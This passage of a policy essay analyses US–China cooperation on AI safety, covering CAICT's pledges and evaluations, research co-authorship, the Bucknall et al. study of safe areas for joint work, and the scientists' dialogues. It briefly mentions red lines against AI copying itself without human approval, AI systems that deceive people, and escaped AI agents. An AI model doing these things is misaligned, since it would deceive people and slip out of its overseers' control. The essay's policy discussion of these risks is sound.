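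The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments. According to the Chinese security site Secrss, CAICT led the launch of a revised version in July 2025 that added frontier risks and international cooperation, and it promised to follow up with disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats DeepSeek's absence from this second round as a warning sign. But research institutes launched the revised version, so DeepSeek's absence may mean little.

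ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them as medium risk but anonymised most of the detailed results. Those results may be enough for a Chinese regulator who knows the names, but an American official can't use them to find out which company kept its pledges.

### Why companies are an imperfect guide to states

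A company that breaks a promise answers to customers, investors and courts. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, but no authority can fine a government for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, so states should find it easier to break their word. Restraint is also riskier for states because they fear military defeat, not just lost sales.

Companies' relationships with their governments also differ between the two countries. An American company's pledge shows very little about what Washington intends. In China, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. A pledge organised by a ministry's think tank is thus closer to official policy, and Singer notes that earlier pledges by the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for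 Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. But official backing may have diplomatic motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing supported China's new AI safety network mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions.

The finding about pause pledges is the most likely to carry over to states. Companies made a demanding promise when they could expect not to have to act on it soon, then loosened it as their models grew more capable and competitors remained free to continue. Governments that promise restraint without a matching commitment from their rivals would face similar pressure.

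### Research without a treaty

Scientists can cooperate without promises from either government. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, and China's rank may reflect the size of its research community more than any special effort to cooperate.

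China reached first place two years before the G20 adopted its AI principles, so the governments' shared principles cannot explain how the collaboration began. The data also end before the Bletchley summit, so they can't show whether its declaration encouraged more collaboration.

In the same study, Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could share with the least danger. They consider four risks: that joint work makes AI more powerful everywhere, helps the rival more than one's own side, reveals secrets, or gives someone an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

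| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or one side hides a back door in the method |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | The same tools help someone build stronger models |
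| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Testers reveal secrets, or techniques that draw more ability out of a model |

The 22 researchers judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. This is their considered opinion, not an experimental result, and they did not try to rank the areas by benefit. Tests of whether a model can help hackers might prevent more harm than a shared standard, but the tests are sensitive because they may require knowledge of a country's own weaknesses.

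The easy areas still matter. For example, the planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing appears to lack a common definition of an incident. Rival states have also shared technology much closer to a weapon. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet officers could not fire a nuclear weapon on their own.

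### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the American organisation Safe AI Forum, are the best-known unofficial meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, counts five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed the danger of AI systems that deceive people.

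Two months after the Beijing session, companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The idea is similar to the session's red lines, but it was already circulating among AI companies, so the timing is weak evidence of influence. The scientists' influence on other researchers is easier to trace. Participants in the Venice session recommended research on verification, and Bucknall and colleagues cite that recommendation in explaining why they examined the area. Governments have been slower to take up the scientists' proposals. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, and neither government's list of results from the September 2026 summit contains the five red lines. Li points out that many participants in the scientists' sessions advise their governments, so they may have had influence that outsiders can't see.

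Li argues more broadly that policy cooperation between the two countries broke down after Trump returned to office while research cooperation "intensified". As evidence, Li lists activities that continued. Brookings and Tsinghua kept meeting and updated their glossary in January 2026. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed a statement in Singapore on priorities for safety research. In March 2026, the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced AI. Li credits private foundations, which paid for much of this work, and contrasts the research cooperation with American–Chinese cooperation on climate change, which shrank when the White House lost interest.

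The list shows that research ties survived, which is notable, but not that they grew. Three of the scientists' five sessions took place before Trump returned and two after, which suggests a steady pace at best. The co-authorship figures end in 2022, more than two years before the supposed increase, so they can't confirm or refute it. The other half of the argument is also dated, since Li doubted that any official framework would emerge under this administration and the governments have since held talks.

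Li also concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers. For example, there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work. Western researchers may wonder whether a Chinese colleague at a state-linked institute is free to disagree with the government.

### Shared danger or shared words

Some analysts think governments cooperate because they fear the same accident, and their ethics hardly matter. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points to the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted to avoid a launch caused by a misunderstanding. The permissive action links fit this view well, since Washington and Moscow agreed on little else. Shared attitudes can even work against safety. Werbach suggests that both governments' enthusiasm for facial recognition might lead them to jointly resist limits on its use.

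Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, while the two exchange some warnings and testing methods. Only the exchange would count as cooperation in the strict sense. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. But experts who question each other for a day can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. Officials who have never studied how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities would struggle to fake that knowledge. Detailed knowledge is therefore modest evidence that a government understands the danger, though not that it will give anything up to avoid it.

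A shared danger is not a reliable predictor either. Scientists in both countries had warned about losing control of AI well before 2025, but the governments held no talks that year. Many of the abilities that make AI dangerous are also useful to armies and spies. Werbach observes that neither country is likely to give up using AI to find unknown software flaws, however much it fears the other doing so. It is also easy to find a common interest behind any successful agreement in hindsight, so the claim that shared danger predicts cooperation is only useful if someone names the narrow risk before the governments act.

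Supporters of the glossary reply that even governments with a common interest need common terms. This is true for incident warnings, since a duty officer has to know within hours whether to report an escaped AI agent. But shared definitions of technical terms such as "incident", "severity" and "loss of control" would help the officer decide, while an agreement that AI should be fair and human-centred would not.
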